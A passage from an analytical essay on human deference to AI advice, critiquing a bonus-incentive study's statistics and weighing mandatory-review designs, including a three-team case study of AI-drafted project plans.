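The targeted bonus made people accept fewer of the AI's answers, both on images where humans do better and on images where the AI does better. Holstein and colleagues describe the latter as under-reliance. Yet accuracy on the images where the AI does better went up, which suggests that people weren't ignoring good advice. Many seem to have chosen to solve the problem themselves and then entered the AI answer they had just seen. The share of self-solved answers that matched the AI's rose from 17% without a bonus to 32% with the targeted bonus and 45% with the flat one. Some of these people may have agreed with the AI, but several admitted copying its answers for the money. The acceptance figures therefore exaggerate how much the bonuses reduced deference.

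The targeted bonus produced an overall gain of one percentage point, or 0.09 standard deviations. A difference that small between two groups of 60 people would not normally be statistically significant. The reported p-value below 0.001 seems to result from how the researchers weighted participants, so it probably makes the finding look more certain than it is. The gain of about seven points on the images where humans do better is more encouraging.

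The targeted bonus also increased cognitive load (p = 0.027), and people completed fewer images. Multiplying average accuracy by the average number of images completed gives about 16.3 correct answers per person without a bonus and 15.4 with the targeted bonus. An employer who needed every image classified within a fixed time would have done better without the bonus.

### When a remedy adds to the load

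Requiring people to think harder can conflict with reducing their cognitive load. In the earlier model of checking, people defer when a check takes too much effort or achieves too little. If the software makes the registrar enter a diagnosis before it shows its own, he can no longer accept its answer without first giving his. But he can type a guess, and if he has no confidence in it, he has little reason to defend it when the software disagrees. The time this takes may also leave him more rushed on the next film. A measure that reduces deference on one case in the laboratory could therefore increase it over a whole shift.

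This does not always happen. The AI devil's advocates made groups write more, but the groups did not report a noticeably higher workload. People who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation still over-relied on it less, even under time pressure. The risk is probably greatest when a system requires the same reflection on every case, including the many where its advice is right. A hospital could require a first reading only when the software reports low confidence or the possible harm is serious, though the software will sometimes report high confidence in a wrong answer.

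Mandatory review can also take less time than working without AI. In *Cognitive Offloading in Agile Teams*, Caraeni, Shick and Lan (2026) followed three software teams that built the same web page for a client. One team carried out a plan written entirely by an AI, one planned without AI, and one had to review an AI's draft plan and look for risks it had missed.

| | AI plan, no review | No AI | AI draft with mandatory review |
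|---|---|---|---|
| Planning time | 0.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Risks documented in advance, as a share of those that materialised | 36.4% | 78.6% | 86.7% |
| Work that had to be redone | 14.2% | 9.1% | 8.6% |

The AI missed seven risks that later materialised, all specific to this client's technical setup. One was a conflict between two pieces of software, which the team using the AI discovered partway through and spent 7.2 hours fixing. The team without AI had foreseen that conflict and set aside 1.5 hours to check for it.

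This is a case study of three teams, and differences between the people in them could explain much of the result. Caraeni and colleagues designed the review after analysing how the other two teams had performed on the same project, so they already knew which kinds of risks a draft was likely to miss. The team with the unreviewed plan had no say in the planning, so its results show what the AI overlooked but not how readily people would have accepted the AI's plan if free to question it.
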